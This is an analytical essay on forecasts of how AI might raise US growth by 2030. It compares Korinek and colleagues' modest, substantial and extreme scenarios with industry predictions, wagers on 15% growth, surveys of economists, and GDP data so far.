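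With a saving of a third and labour's share at 60%, these values give a TFP gain of about 0.3% so far. That is already more than 40% of what Acemoglu expected over ten years, and AI is still getting cheaper. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the price American businesses pay for a given amount of AI text fell by 41% in about half a year. Acemoglu's forecast therefore looks too low. Aghion and Bunel's forecast requires a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly six times the pace so far. Both comparisons depend on the 10% figure, which is a judgement.

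### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use an extended version of the formula to describe the American economy in 2030. Anthropic's research institute published their paper in September 2026. Co-author Charles Jones has been a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June, according to a note in 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of an earlier article by Jones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's future, but the paper lists every input, so readers can check which results follow from which assumptions.

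In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. It either helps a worker with a task or does the task itself, in which case capital replaces labour. Firms then need fewer cognitive workers, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Higher returns also attract more investment. Tasks substitute poorly for one another (the elasticity of substitution is 0.5), so the tasks that people still perform limit output.

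| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP in 2030, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock in 2030, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
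| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year and unemployment would be 3.8%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, and the substantial one matches forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023.

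As with the 2024 papers, most of the gap between the scenarios comes from multiplying several assumptions together. AI does 4% of the economy's human work in the modest scenario (20% of 20%) and 30% in the extreme one (60% of 50%). It also saves more each time in the extreme scenario, so the TFP gain there is about 20 times as large.

In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by 3% and GDP by 8%, and most of the difference comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger. Capital in the model is worth 3.5 years of GDP, so this increase amounts to about $16 trillion of extra machines, buildings and software by the start of 2030. By Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest technology companies will invest about $2.5 trillion between 2024 and 2027, partly to replace old equipment. That is much closer to the $2.7 trillion of extra capital in the modest scenario than to the $16 trillion in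 the substantial one.

The extreme scenario requires extra capital worth about two years of American GDP. Even if GDP were 32% higher from mid-2026 onwards, the extra output would total only 1.1 years of GDP by 2030, so Americans would have to cut consumption sharply or borrow heavily from abroad. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital respond more strongly than five years of normal saving would allow, because investors around the world finance computing equipment and builders can install it within a year or two. With a weaker response, GDP rises by 21% instead of 32%, but the capital stock still has to be a third larger. With no extra capital, GDP could rise by no more than TFP, or about 13%. The 15% growth rate therefore depends on building capital extremely fast as well as capable AI.

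Growth at that rate might also be brief. In the model, AI use follows an S-shaped curve capped at 62% of all work, the share in cognitive occupations. In the extreme scenario, the share of work done by AI rises by 13 percentage points during 2029, but it would rise by only 5 points during 2032 if the curve continued. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios at 2030, largely because the model leaves out robots. Unless robots or faster research then sustained growth, the extreme scenario would produce a large one-off rise in output rather than a new growth regime.

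In the model, faster research adds very little before 2030. AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so 32% more GDP pays for only 32% more research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is just 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since the model omits the feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues study. The model can include gains from self-improving AI only through the assumed saving on each task.

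According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about its scenarios. Some thought the extreme one was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. More than one argued that the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle objects that almost all studies of AI examine how much it can raise productivity, and few consider what people will want the extra output for. The model assumes that firms sell everything they produce. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher, so the owners of capital would have to spend or invest nearly all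 the gain. Until 2030, however, the problem would be too much demand, because building so much capital would use up more than the entire gain in output. Weak demand would be a greater danger once the building slowed.

### Forecasts of 10% growth or more

Several well-known people in the AI industry expect growth about as fast as in the extreme scenario, or faster. Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas treat Douglas's forecast as growth of 100% a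 year, but he did not say how often the economy would double. Two doublings in a decade would require growth of 15% a year, and three would require 23%.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, is more cautious than these forecasters. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that he considers a $44 trillion GDP possible under "singularity-like conditions" but calls the prospect outlandish. The figure matches the extreme scenario, so it isn't independent support for fast growth. Clark also told NPR that AI would keep improving very fast but spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume.

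Some economic models do produce such growth rates. Potlogea and Ho report that growth above 30% a year in Epoch AI's GATE model requires AI to automate 50% to 70% of tasks, and that growth usually still accelerates greatly when bottlenecks are much tighter than the default. The extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with AI doing about 27% of tasks on its own. But both models let investment respond very strongly. Saving matters as much in a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports that the model produces the higher or lower rate depending on how saving responds to automation.

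O'Neill and colleagues attribute most of the gap between forecasts to disagreement about what AI will be able to do, since AI researchers expect systems that can do almost any intellectual task and most economists do not. That disagreement explains Acemoglu's low forecast better than the position of Moll and Imas, who call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline.

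That baseline is high by historical standards. At 4.5% a year, the American economy would nearly double in 15 years. At 1.8%, the rate the Congressional Budget Office projects, it would grow by about 30%. Moll and Imas make no claim about growth in 2080 or 2100, so they leave open whether AI will eventually start a much faster regime. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that another economist, Gad Levanon, expects growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. He thinks better AI will lead to a second investment boom, in products such as robots and driverless lorries.

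### Five conditions for explosive growth

Nolan lists five things that, in Moll's view, would all have to go right:

1. Automation spreads through the economy far faster than ever before.
2. People keep spending on the things AI makes cheap.
3. There is enough demand for all the new output.
4. No major cyber incident involving AI derails trust and investment.
5. AI begins to improve itself through automated research.

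Judging by history, the first condition is the most likely obstacle. In the extreme scenario, firms automate more than 8% of the remaining tasks each year, about five times the pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. The second condition fails if Baumol's cost disease shifts spending towards things that AI cannot make cheap.

Progress is most visible on the fifth condition, since METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But explosive growth may not require this condition. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% a year without any improvement in technology if AI workers are cheap enough.

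Listing five conditions for an outcome can make it look less likely than it is. If each condition had an independent 50% chance, all five would hold only 3% of the time, but if each had an 80% chance, all five would hold 33% of the time. Meeting one condition would also make another more likely, because AI that automated research would probably help firms automate other work.

Moll suspects that people in the AI industry are extrapolating from their own industry to the whole economy. He compares them to the industry insiders who misjudged how Germany's economy would cope with the 2022 gas crisis. Software is a poor guide to construction or nursing, because companies can copy it instantly and test it cheaply. Economists can make the opposite mistake by extrapolating from machines that never did most cognitive work. Moll and Imas avoid the simplest version of that mistake, since they forecast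 growth well above the historical trend.

### A bet on 15%

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the largest stake, bet $240,000 against $60,000 that growth would stay below a fixed threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen took the other side. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Using the peak prevents a rebound from a recession from counting, and another clause excludes AI systems from the population count.

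The extreme scenario would settle the bet in early 2030. Growth of 4% to 5%, which Moll and Imas expect, would not come close to the threshold.

At odds of four to one, someone who put the chance of fast growth at exactly 20% would expect to break even by betting on it. The odds are weak evidence of what the bettors believe, because money would probably matter less to them in a much richer world. Someone betting on fast growth wins only in that world, so they might accept the bet only if they thought the chance was well above 20%.

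EconoTimes later described a larger version of Moll's bet, with stakes of $80,000 against $20,000. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined the side betting on fast growth, and Robin Hanson had joined the side betting against it. Hanson's growth modes imply that output will one day double every few weeks. But most of his methods put the start of that mode after 2060, so he can consistently bet against 15% growth by 2033.

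An earlier bet had similar odds but a harder condition and a later deadline. Matthew Barnett staked $1,000 against $4,000 that world output or energy use would exceed 130% of its previous peak in some year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*.

### Surveys of economists and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, worked with the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities to survey five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) describes the groups as academic economists, employees of leading AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with very accurate records, and members of the public.

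The median forecast in every group surveyed was GDP growth of 2.5% a year by 2030. Morningstar compares this with official baselines of 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The groups also expected more growth than eight of nine major institutional forecasters. The median employee of an AI company in this survey forecast 2.5%, although Moll and Imas write that predictions of double-digit growth are common among AI insiders.

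On average, the economists surveyed gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. An economist who assigns that probability and expects 2% growth if progress is slow and 2.5% overall must expect growth to average only about 2.8% across the moderate and rapid scenarios. This calculation is rough because it combines an average probability with a median forecast, but it suggests that most economists expected even fast AI progress to have little effect on output by 2030.

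People's views about AI's abilities can imply much faster growth than they forecast when asked directly. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they ran each person's answers through their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% a year, about twice what the public forecast in the institute's survey. The later date may explain part of the difference. The rest could be because people underestimate what capable AI would do to the economy, or because the model overstates it, for instance by assuming too much investment.

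The institute's respondents answered before most of 2026's progress in AI, so their forecasts may be out of date. But EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that the institute had also found that roughly four in five respondents in each group thought the world would look much the same at the end of 2030 as it did in 2026. That question wasn't about GDP, and the economy could grow somewhat faster even if the world looked much the same. The institute's analysts said growth might stay modest for reasons such as slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, ageing populations and trade conflict.

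### What GDP shows so far

AI's clearest effect on American GDP so far comes from building data centres, but estimates of its size vary widely. EconoTimes cites a report that AI-related investment contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth in the four quarters to September 2026. Furman estimated in November that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

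Imports explain much of the difference. If a company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100,000, and because statisticians subtract imports, GDP doesn't change. A figure for investment's contribution includes the purchase but not the subtraction, which is recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Furman's estimate is therefore the better measure of the spending's effect on American output, though neither figure measures the effect of using AI. Furman saw only small and debatable signs of that effect in productivity.

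The official figures may also miss part of what AI contributes. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that companies often record the cost of training models and preparing data as an operating expense, so the accounts do not count it as investment. The IMF concludes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution because it includes huge capital outlays, but also understate AI's wider effect on productivity.

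Benefits to users are even harder to measure. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM refers to modern advanced machine-learning models), J. Bradford De Long argues that AI will benefit its users substantially but doubts that GDP or profits will reflect this. Someone who gets a free answer from a chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $200 is better off, but measured spending on legal advice falls.

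Like hidden investment, free AI answers could cause growth statistics to miss a modest gain, but not explosive growth. For the statistics to miss one extra percentage point of growth a year, the unmeasured value of these answers would have to rise by another $300 billion every year, or more than $1,000 per adult.

Weak productivity data do not yet rule out any of the three scenarios, because all of them start from the same low use of AI in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Data on AI use should distinguish them sooner than GDP data. In mid-2026 AI did about 1.4% of the economy's human work. In the model, that share would reach 1.9% by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. Such small shares will be difficult to measure, but the extreme scenario's tripling within a year should be visible.

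The table lists the main forecasts by the assumption on which each depends most. Growth rates are per year.

| Forecast | Horizon | Measure | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | TFP up 0.66% in total | AI affects a fifth of tasks, and firms automate under a quarter of those |
| Aghion and Bunel | Ten years from 2024 | TFP up 6.8% in total | AI affects three-fifths of tasks, and firms automate half of those |
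| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | 2060 | Income per person 15% above trend | Automation continues at its historical pace |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2030 | GDP growth of 2.4% | AI does 4% of human work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median | 2030 | GDP growth of 2.5% | Better AI raises output slowly |
| Clancy | Next growth acceleration | Growth per person of 2.8% | AI adds to growth instead of multiplying it |
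| Levanon | To 2031 | GDP growth of 3% to 4% | No recession, and a second investment boom |
| Moll and Imas | Next 10 to 15 years | GDP growth of 4% to 5% | Economic effects lag well behind AI's abilities |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2030 | GDP growth of 5.4% | AI does 12% of human work, and investment rises sharply |
| Amodei | Not specified | GDP growth of 10% to 15% | Very capable AI spreads quickly through the economy |
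| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2030 | GDP growth of 15.4% | AI does 30% of human work, and capital worth two years of GDP appears by 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | The decade from 2024 | GDP growth of 30% or more | AI automates most work, including research |
| Davidson and colleagues | Six years after full automation of software research | Growth becomes infinite in the model | Research loops overcome diminishing returns to ideas |
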